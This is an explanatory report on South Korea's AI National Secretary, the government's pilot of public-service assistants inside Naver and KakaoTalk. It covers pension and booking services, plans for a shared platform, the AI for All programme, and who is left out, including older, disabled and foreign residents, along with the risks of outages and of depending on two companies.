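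3. A chosen company adds the service to its app.
4. A driver picks a date in the app, which sends the request through the API, and the Authority's system records the booking.

The driver doesn't have to visit the Authority's website, but the Authority still controls the dates and keeps the record. If the Authority's system goes down, the app can't book anything.

Private companies can also add features. Kakao Mobility, Kakao's transport company, alerts drivers when a booking slot opens. Of the people who came to the booking service through an alert, 14,349, or 72.5%, made a booking, according to 장's *"개인정보 활용부터 재난 예방까지"…정부, AI 기반 디지털 행정 혁신 속도* (2026).

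This is one of the few published results that count finished tasks for a connected service. But it measures the connection and the alert, not the AI National Secretary. It probably also overstates the alert's effect, because people who respond to news of a free slot already want one. 장 doesn't report how many alerts Kakao Mobility sent or how many of these drivers would have found a slot anyway.

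In October, the ministry chose Kakao Mobility's service as one of four good examples of the programme. Another was KB Kookmin Bank's app, which connects 16 public services and attracts about two million customers a year. That figure doesn't measure how many finished what they came to do.

### The 21 services selected in June 2026

On 10 June 2026, the ministry announced another 21 services, in addition to the 46 it had opened since 2023. The new services cover health, employment and workers' compensation insurance, bookings, and proof of qualifications. Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Health Insurance Card Issuance and Workers' Compensation Claims Now Available* (2026) lists six of them.

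| Public body | Service |
|---|---|
| National Health Insurance Service | Issue and view a mobile health insurance card |
| Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service | See all of one's medications in one place |
| Korea Workers' Compensation and Welfare Service | Claim back treatment costs after a work injury |
| National Gugak Center | Book traditional music performances |
| Korea Forest Service | Book and manage hiking and trekking trips |
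| Korea Veterans Welfare and Healthcare Corporation | Check a person's status as a recipient of national merit benefits |

The ministry had only selected the services and still had to invite companies and choose among them, so the article's headline was premature in saying that people can now use these services on KakaoTalk. The ministry also set 30 October as the date for an interim review of its support for API development, so some of the APIs were probably unfinished nearly five months later.

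A chat assistant would help much more with some of these services than with others. Someone hurt at work may not know which treatment costs they can claim, and a chat assistant could tell them before they start the form. Someone who needs to show an insurance card at a hospital desk would find a button faster.

The medication list is also far more sensitive than a hiking reservation. It can reveal a psychiatric condition or a pregnancy, so companies should have to meet stricter requirements to connect it. The article doesn't mention whether the ministry will vary its requirements by service.

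### Pensions in KakaoTalk

The National Pension Service, which runs South Korea's main public pension, was the first big addition to Kakao's assistant. The agency signed an agreement with Kakao on 31 March 2026, three weeks after the pilot opened. Kakao (2026) announced that the two would make pension services easier to use and explore using AI in the agency's own work. The first service opened less than six months after the agreement.

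The ministry announced four pension services on 17 September. The table shows the plan that 한 reported and what is known about each service.

| Service | Where | Planned start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check contributions | Kakao's assistant | 17 September | Opened on that date |
| Enrol voluntarily | Kakao's assistant | End of September | Opening not confirmed |
| Report that payments will resume | Woori Bank's app and others | In stages from December | No sign that it has opened |
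| Apply for help with contributions | Woori Bank's app and others | In stages from December | No sign that it has opened |

Users can check their contributions by typing "show me my national pension record" and proving their identity. They then see how much they have paid and for how many months. People normally need at least 120 months of contributions to receive an old-age pension.

Suppose a woman left work to raise her children after paying contributions for 96 months. If the law doesn't require her to contribute now, she may be able to enrol voluntarily and pay for the remaining 24. Under the ministry's plan, the assistant checks whether she can enrol, shows her expected monthly contribution and lets her apply.

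The other two services are for people who pay into the scheme themselves instead of through an employer, such as many of the self-employed. A shopkeeper who stopped paying when his business closed could use one to report that he is ready to resume paying, and the other to apply for help with the contributions if his income is low.

The woman and the shopkeeper might both say "I want to start paying into my pension again", but they need different services, so the assistant would have to ask about their work before choosing one. It would also need information about services in other apps, because the shopkeeper's service is in another app unless Kakao adds it too, which 한's report does not rule out. If the assistant has information only about its own services, it might direct him to voluntary enrolment, which is the wrong procedure for him.

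A mistake in pension enrollment could cost more than one with a certificate, because enrolling commits someone to monthly payments. The pension agency's system should catch ineligible applicants, but it can't check whether eligible ones understand what they are agreeing to. A final confirmation showing the monthly amount would therefore matter even more for pensions, but 한 doesn't describe one.

Kakao may also learn more from pension records than from certificates, which it may never receive in readable form. To show someone's payments in a chat, Kakao's software probably has to receive the figures, unless it opens a page that the pension agency controls.

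### A platform for other AI companies

Only Naver and Kakao run the AI National Secretary so far. The ministry wants to let other AI companies join through an intermediary platform that would connect their assistants to many agencies' systems. The closest it has come to publishing a design is its June plan to build standardised APIs and integration infrastructure for AI services. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry's Hwang Gyu-cheol called Digital Service Opening "the core foundation for AI services".

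Such a platform would reduce the number of connections needed. Ten companies connecting separately to the 46 services opened by June would need 460. If each company and each service connected once to the platform, the total would be 56. A small AI company could then offer the same services as Kakao without negotiating with dozens of agencies.

The platform would probably work roughly as follows. Each agency uses a standard format to describe what its service does, who can use it and what information it needs. The assistant uses these descriptions to pick a service, then sends a request. The platform checks that the company has permission and that the user has proved who they are, then passes the request to the agency and returns the result.

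The descriptions matter more for AI than for ordinary apps. A programmer who adds a "resume pension payments" button reads the instructions once and can ask the agency about anything unclear, but a language model has to choose the right service for every request. A vague description could therefore lead to the same mistake in every connected assistant.

A shared platform would also mean that a single outage, like the one caused by the Daejeon fire, could stop every assistant from issuing certificates or making bookings. The ministry would need a backup in another location.

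If the ministry opened the platform, it would still have to decide which companies may join, what security checks they must pass, whether they may keep the data and who pays for mistakes. Strict conditions would protect users, but only large companies might be able to meet them. The ministry doesn't appear to have published these conditions or an opening date.

### One personalised service from 2027

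On 25 August 2026, the ministry told the Cabinet that it would also link three of its own services (Government24, the National Secretary and the Benefits Notifier) and offer a personalised service through a single point of contact from 2027, 박 reported.

The Benefits Notifier (혜택알리미) is a government service that notifies people of benefits they may qualify for, based on their circumstances. These can include benefits they have never applied for, whereas the National Secretary notification service mostly deals with matters an agency already has on file.

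The three services would work well together. When a couple have a baby, the Benefits Notifier could identify a childcare payment, the National Secretary could message them about it, and Government24 could take the application. By then the portal may also be able to issue any documents they need by chat. Today the parents may have to use each service separately.

The notification service already reaches people in many apps. On 25 November 2026, NHpay and NH Kok Bank, two apps from the NongHyup financial group, also began carrying official notices, according to 이데일리's *놓치기 쉬운 행정정보, NHpay·콕뱅크서도 확인…분야도 확대* (2026). These are almost certainly National Secretary notices, because the ministry announced an expansion of that service on the same day. Notices are easier to add to apps than an assistant is, because the app only has to deliver a message.

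The August strategy also includes round-the-clock AI advice on welfare, safety, tax, farming, and food and medicines. A taxpayer could ask about deductions and deadlines, and a farmer about crop pests. 박 doesn't explain whether people will get this advice through the merged service.

Kim Hyung-chul, who heads the National Information Society Agency, the public body that works with the ministry on Digital Service Opening, has a similar goal. He wants people to use a single AI instead of going from one government site with "24" in its name to another, according to *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것* (장, 2026). The same August strategy, however, relies on another such service, National Safety 24 (국민안전24), to bring together information on disasters.

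A single government service and assistants in many private apps could coexist, because both could use the same APIs. The parents could apply on the government's site or in KakaoTalk, and the same agency would receive the application.

The ministry hasn't explained what will happen to the current pilot, although it plans to give the merged service the same name, the AI National Secretary. 박 doesn't report whether Naver and Kakao will run the merged service, carry it in their apps or continue with separate assistants. The choice affects who sees people's data. The service needs to know about people's income, family and housing to suggest benefits before they ask, and keeping that information on a government system would be much easier to justify than giving it to every connected app.

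### AI for All

AI for All could give people another way to request the same certificates. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose the groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants on 28 August 2026. The government is lending them 512 Nvidia B200 AI chips this year (256 for the top-ranked group and 128 for each of the others) and plans to help pay for the service from 2027, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*.

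AI for All hadn't opened to the public as of early December. 유 (2026) reported in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* that a closed test began on 16 October. The launch is set for 15 December, and the first version will mainly be a general chatbot. 최 and 윤 (2026) reported in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that specialised agents, including ones for booking KTX high-speed trains and finding public benefits, are due from 2027.

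| Group leader | How people would reach it | Planned public services | Closest existing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, web, phone calls and texts | 83 kinds of certificate | AI National Secretary |
| KT | App, web, the Daum portal and internet TV | Suggestions of benefits to apply for | Benefits Notifier |
| Kakao | KakaoTalk, and later phones and home appliances | Applications for public services | AI National Secretary |

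SK Telecom's plan overlaps most clearly with the AI National Secretary, which already offers the resident registration certificate. SK Telecom's service would issue that certificate and other documents by connecting to Government24 and to PASS, the mobile carriers' identity app. The overlap may not waste much money if both services use the same government system to produce the documents. But there would be two models that might interpret the same request differently, and two sets of rules on personal data.

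SK Telecom would let people who don't use apps call or text a number and have the AI answer. The company also wants its AI to phone shops and government offices on a user's behalf, including places without an API. That might save the user time, but an official would have to answer the call. If thousands of people used it to ask about opening hours, an API or a better website would be much more efficient for everyone.

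Kakao's two projects could confuse people even more because both would be in KakaoTalk. A user who wants a certificate could ask Guppi, the existing government assistant, or try Kakao's AI for All chatbot. The simplest solution would be for the chatbot to pass the request to Guppi, or for both to use the same connection, but Kakao hasn't announced either. 서 (2026) reports in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* that LG CNS, an IT company in Kakao's group, will help connect public data and systems, but doesn't mention the AI National Secretary.

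These connections probably won't all be ready at launch. 최 and 윤 reported that in late November the science ministry was still discussing public data with other ministries. KT's first version will mainly answer questions, according to 안 (2026) in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*. So at first AI for All may often explain how to get a document without being able to issue it, much as AI Government24 did in March.

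The rules for access also need work. 이 argued in November that people should be able to check which permissions they have given an AI assistant and which government information it has used. Such a record would also suit the AI National Secretary, because someone who asked for one certificate could see whether the assistant had accessed any other information.

Kakao is aiming for 5 million monthly users of its AI for All service by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026). A launch on 15 December would leave about two weeks to reach the first target. Any user figure Kakao publishes will be easy to mistake for the number of people who use the AI National Secretary in the same app.

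### A new interior minister

On 23 November 2026, President Lee Jae-myung nominated Han Jun-ho, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, to lead the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. Han would succeed Yoon Ho-jung, who opened the AI National Secretary in March. 문 (2026) reported in *李, 국정원장에 강금실 파격 인사…외교 임웅순·통일 홍익표* that the president's chief of staff cited Han's parliamentary work on AI, land and transport. Nominees face a parliamentary hearing before they take office.

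The plans will probably survive the change of minister. The ministry presented them at a Cabinet meeting chaired by the president, who has now picked a close ally to run the ministry. Two days after the nomination, the ministry was still expanding its notices and sending agencies the new design guideline. But the chief of staff didn't mention the AI National Secretary or the merged service in the statement, so it isn't a commitment to either.

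The dates are less certain than the plans. The pilot opened more than two months late, and for the merged service the ministry must connect three existing services and decide what Naver and Kakao will do. A new minister could also reasonably ask why two ministries are building assistants that issue the same certificates.

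## Who benefits and who is left out when public services move into private apps?

The ministry's case for using Naver and KakaoTalk is that people already have the apps and can ask for a document in ordinary words. Working-age adults fit this description well. In a 2025 Ministry of Science and ICT survey of 2,500 people aged 19 to 69, 92.5% named KakaoTalk as their most-used messenger and 67.5% named Naver as their main search portal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Everyone Complained About Leaving, But Half of Online Shopping Is Still Coupang*.

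That survey left out everyone over 69. In 2025, 79.2% of people aged 65 and over used the internet, up from 55.2% in 2020 (김, 2026, *65세 이상 1112만명, 인구 5명 중 1명꼴…삶 만족도는 1.8%p 뒷걸음*). For the whole population, DigitalToday reported a figure of 95.0%. About 96% of older people used a messenger, and nearly all of those used KakaoTalk. The 96% must be a share of older internet users, since it is higher than the share of older people who go online. On that reading, about three-quarters of older people use KakaoTalk and roughly 2.7 million don't.

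### The ministry's own survey

The ministry also surveys how people use online public services. The latest edition seems to be 행정안전부's *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서*, based on a survey of 4,000 people aged 16 to 74 in August and September 2024. That was a year and a half before the AI National Secretary opened, so the results can't measure its effect, but they help identify the people it could reach.

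Some of the results support the ministry. People were more likely to look for online public services through private sites and apps such as Naver and Kakao (44.5%) than on Government24 (39.2%). The pilot's two functions were also popular. Of those who used online public services, 76.7% had viewed or obtained documents, and 62.9% had booked or applied for public services and facilities.

| Result in 2024 | Everyone aged 16–74 | People in their 30s | People aged 60–74 |
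|---|---|---|---|
| Used public services on a mobile device | 81.9% | 93.5% | 66.7% |
| Found it easy to locate the right site or app (people who searched) | 75.9% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Knew of public services that use AI | 76.2% | 87.8% | 55.1% |
| Had used one | 16.4% | 23.4% | 5.0% |

Most of the older group (83.7%) had used some online public service, about ten percentage points more than the year before. But fewer than half of those who searched found the right place easily. Letting people ask in ordinary words addresses this problem.

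Teenagers could benefit too. Only 76.9% of people aged 16 to 19 had used online public services, down 15 points in a year, though the drop may partly reflect a small sample. The main reason non-users gave was that they didn't know where to find what they needed. A teenager who needs a first official document probably knows KakaoTalk much better than Government24.

The 8% of people who didn't use online services at all are harder to win over. They could give several reasons.

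| Reason | Share of non-users | Would a chat assistant help? |
|---|---|---|
| A visit or phone call seems more convenient | 49.7% | Only if they try it and change their minds |
| Authentication and procedures are complicated | 42.8% | With the procedures, but not much with authentication |
| They don't know where to find the service | 41.1% | Yes |
| They worry about leaks of personal data | 33.3% | Probably not, since another company would be involved |

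Among non-users aged 60 to 74, 9.0% intended to start using online services, compared with 22.6% of all non-users. The assistants will probably do more for people who already use online services with some difficulty than for people who avoid them. The survey included no one over 74, so it missed many of the people most likely to need help.

### Older people and the authentication screen

Lacking a smartphone is no longer the main obstacle for older people. *60대 이상 96%가 스마트폰 쓰지만...기차표 예약도 키오스크도 "얘야, 대신 해다오"* (김, 2026) cites a mid-2026 Gallup Korea finding that 96% of people aged 60 and over used one. The article also describes a woman who exchanges photos on KakaoTalk and listens to music on YouTube, but phones her son whenever she needs a train ticket or a hospital appointment. He says she gets frightened when a complicated authentication step or a payment window appears. When she urgently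 needed her banking app and couldn't reach him, she went to a nearby phone shop for help.

She is close to the ideal user in the ministry's argument. The AI National Secretary could help her through most of the steps to get a certificate, but she would then reach the kind of screen where she gets stuck now. Lee reported that Kakao also plans to add KTX and SRT train tickets, which would cover one of her regular requests but add a payment step.

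Not having to install an app would matter more to a man in his 80s whom 한승곤 (2026) interviewed near Tapgol Park in central Seoul for *"AI가 뭔데 이렇게 난리예요?"*. He can make calls and check text messages, but he struggles to install apps or sign up for them, and gets confused when several notices appear on the screen. If a relative had already set up KakaoTalk for him, he wouldn't have to install anything to use the assistant. Most of the older people the reporter met that day had never heard of AI agents. A man in his 60s said he asked his children for help but felt sorry for bothering them every time.

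The assistants don't appear to offer a proper way for such children to help. The son in the first article can't request his mother's certificate from his own KakaoTalk account, because the authentication would identify him. He would need her phone and credentials, as would a shop employee. At a community centre, he could collect the document with her written authorisation. A digital version of that authorisation might help older people more than a better language model would.

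*노인의 디지털 정보화 수준이 인공지능 서비스 활용도에 미치는 영향* (김효주, 홍석호 and 장은하, 2026) sorted 1,239 internet users aged 65 and over from a 2023 survey into people who solved problems themselves, people who relied heavily on helpers, and a digitally excluded group that was older, less educated and more often female. In the first two groups, people who used digital services more also used AI services more. In the excluded group, no measure of digital access, skill or use had a statistically significant link to AI use.

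This is a reason to doubt that a short smartphone course would get the excluded group using the AI National Secretary, though the study compared people at a single point in time and didn't test any training. The data are from 2023, before many of today's AI services existed. The researchers recommend different support for each group and policies that encourage people to use helpers.

### What voice does and doesn't solve

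People can speak to Kakao's assistant instead of typing on a small keyboard, which helps those who aren't sure how to spell a document's name. Speaking could also help people with a hand tremor or limited arm movement.

But the user must still open KakaoTalk, find the assistant, understand its reply and prove their identity. Voice may even add a difficulty, because someone who struggles to read the screen can't easily check whether the assistant recognized the right document. For the man near Tapgol Park, an ordinary phone number would probably be more useful than a microphone button.

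SK Telecom and Kakao's group both plan to offer access by phone as part of AI for All, with Kakao's group using LG Uplus's telephone AI (김동원, 2026, *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다*). Neither plan gives the AI National Secretary a phone line.

### Disability, language and missing credentials

Chat could suit some disabled people well. A deaf person can complete a request in text without phoning an office, and someone who has trouble travelling can avoid the trip. How well it works for a blind person depends on whether a screen reader can handle every button, the authentication screen and the finished certificate. Neither Naver nor Kakao appears to have published an accessibility test of the whole process.

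South Korea's general record on digital accessibility is mediocre. In the science ministry's 2025 survey, 1,000 websites had an average accessibility score of 70.4 points, DigitalToday reported. In the same survey, digitally vulnerable groups were at 77.9% of the general public's level of digital access and use, after five years of improvement. These figures don't measure the two assistants, but they are a reason not to assume that the assistants are accessible. The ministry asked people in its e-government survey whether they had a disability, but the survey's summary breaks the results down only by age.

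Foreign residents usually prove their registration with a different document from the resident registration certificate, and there is no public confirmation that the assistants offer it. The language models can probably handle requests in English or Vietnamese, but that wouldn't translate the authentication screens or official forms. Mobile identity checks can also fail when a phone company's record of a foreign name differs from the immigration record.

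Someone without a smartphone can't use either assistant in the ordinary way. Someone who has a smartphone but no Korean number in their own name may be able to open the app and ask questions but then fail the identity check. This could affect a newly arrived worker, or an older person whose number is registered in their child's name.

Lacking a Naver or Kakao account is the easiest barrier to get around, as long as the other app or Government24, the government's own portal, is available. Some people have no account because they don't want to give a private company their data, so the portal is their main way to use these services.

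### The routes outside the apps

Government24 still issues documents online, and people can also use self-service kiosks or go to a community centre. Going in person was still the most common way to use public services in 2024, when the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (행정안전부) found that 65.1% of users had done so. Kiosk use was 45.5%, up 26 points in one year.

Kiosks are important for people without a phone because they can identify a resident by fingerprint, but not everyone can use them. Kiho Jeong's slides for the United Nations Development Programme (2025) include ordering kiosks that are out of reach for disabled people, as well as taxis and train bookings that older people can't manage without an app. Those examples are commercial, but a government kiosk with a high screen would cause the same problem.

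The ministry also plans more in-person help. According to Digital Today, it intends to pilot "complaint managers", staff who handle a complicated case from start to finish, in 22 cities, counties and districts. Each would have two to five managers, or 44 to 110 in total. They would deal with matters such as building permits and welfare, so they are unlikely to shorten the queue for ordinary certificates.

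The pilot hasn't taken any of these routes away. But agencies could later treat falling demand at the counter as a reason to cut staff or opening hours, even though the people still coming are the ones who can't switch. Saving app users a few minutes wouldn't justify those cuts.

### What Naver and Kakao gain

The most obvious gain for the platforms is more visits, but certificates alone won't bring many because most people need official documents only occasionally. In 2024, only 14.8% of people who used online public services made bookings or applications at least once a month, and the share who obtained documents that often was no higher. Someone who books a badminton court every week is more valuable to Naver, especially if they also reserve a restaurant afterwards.

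Naver and Kakao may gain more from the users that public services bring to their AI agents. About 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI, and around 21 million of them don't pay for it, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026). Many use foreign services such as ChatGPT. Naver and Kakao may struggle to build a better general model than OpenAI, but they can offer access to South Korean public records. Someone who gets used to asking Kakao for certificates may ask it for other things too.

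Running the pilot also gives Naver and Kakao a public project to show future government customers. Kakao won a place in AI for All less than six months after the assistant opened, though there is no evidence that the pilot led to this. SK Telecom and KT won places without running the AI National Secretary, and Naver doesn't lead any of the three groups.

### Does the government pay them?

Nothing public indicates that the government pays Naver or Kakao to run the AI National Secretary. No fee appears in accounts of the October 2025 signing or the launch. Each company most likely pays for its own model and staff and expects to benefit in other ways, though only the agreements themselves could settle this.

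The government supports Kakao through AI for All. Besides lending chips, the science ministry plans to help pay for running the models and developing agents, then phase out this funding once the services earn revenue, according to Kim and Han.

How the companies will make money is unsettled. The science ministry wants basic functions to stay free but will let companies look for ways to make money that don't harm the public purpose. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, told 김동원 that search advertising had solved this problem for the early internet and that AI needs its own new revenue model.

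### Dependence on two companies

The ministry doesn't control the design of either app. Naver or Kakao could move the assistant to a less visible menu, change its terms or close it. Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't tell how much notice the companies would have to give. A company could also favour its own services, for instance by showing a partner's restaurant after a booking.

The ministry responds that more apps will join. This is believable because the older notification service has already spread well beyond Naver and KakaoTalk. Kim and Han reported that the science ministry likewise planned from the start to choose two or three platforms for AI for All, so that no single company would have a monopoly.

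More apps would make it easier to leave Naver or Kakao, but the new entrants may be other large companies. In the AI for All competition, 50 of the 100 points in the presentation round were for accessibility and plans to attract users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for contributing to the domestic AI industry. This weighting is a sensible way to reach many people quickly, but it also favours companies that already have many users.

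A tenth app also wouldn't help someone who can't pass the identity check in the first nine. For that person, and for anyone who distrusts all the companies, the useful alternative is a public service.

### When the app or the government system fails

On 15 October 2022, a fire at a data centre in Pangyo cut off Kakao's servers. KakaoTalk's messaging was down for about ten hours, and some of Kakao's other services took days to recover. If a similar outage happened now, nobody could reach the AI National Secretary through KakaoTalk, even if the government's systems were working normally.

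Naver's assistant and Government24 could still issue the certificate. But people who normally prove their identity with a Kakao credential would need another one, so the outage might also lock some of them out of Government24. A second app is a backup only if the user has set it up in advance and the two companies don't both depend on whatever failed. In 2022 Naver also had servers in the Pangyo data centre and lost some functions, though it recovered much faster than Kakao.

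The Daejeon fire of September 2025 was the opposite case. In a similar failure today, both apps might open normally and their models might still generate an explanation of what a resident registration certificate is, but neither app could provide the certificate if the ministry's issuance system were down. Bookings would fail in both apps if Share Nuri went down.

| What fails | Kakao's assistant | Naver's assistant | Government24 |
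|---|---|---|---|
| KakaoTalk | Unavailable | Works | Works, with another way to log in if needed |
| The Naver app | Works | Unavailable | Works, with another way to log in if needed |
| The certificate issuance system | Can chat, but can't issue | Can chat, but can't issue | Can't issue electronic certificates |

The last row would change only if the ministry had a backup of its own system and could switch to it quickly. Adding more apps wouldn't change it. Even a community centre may be unable to help during a government outage if its staff rely on the same records. A bank could make things easier by accepting the document a few days late, since the customer has no control over a fire in Daejeon.
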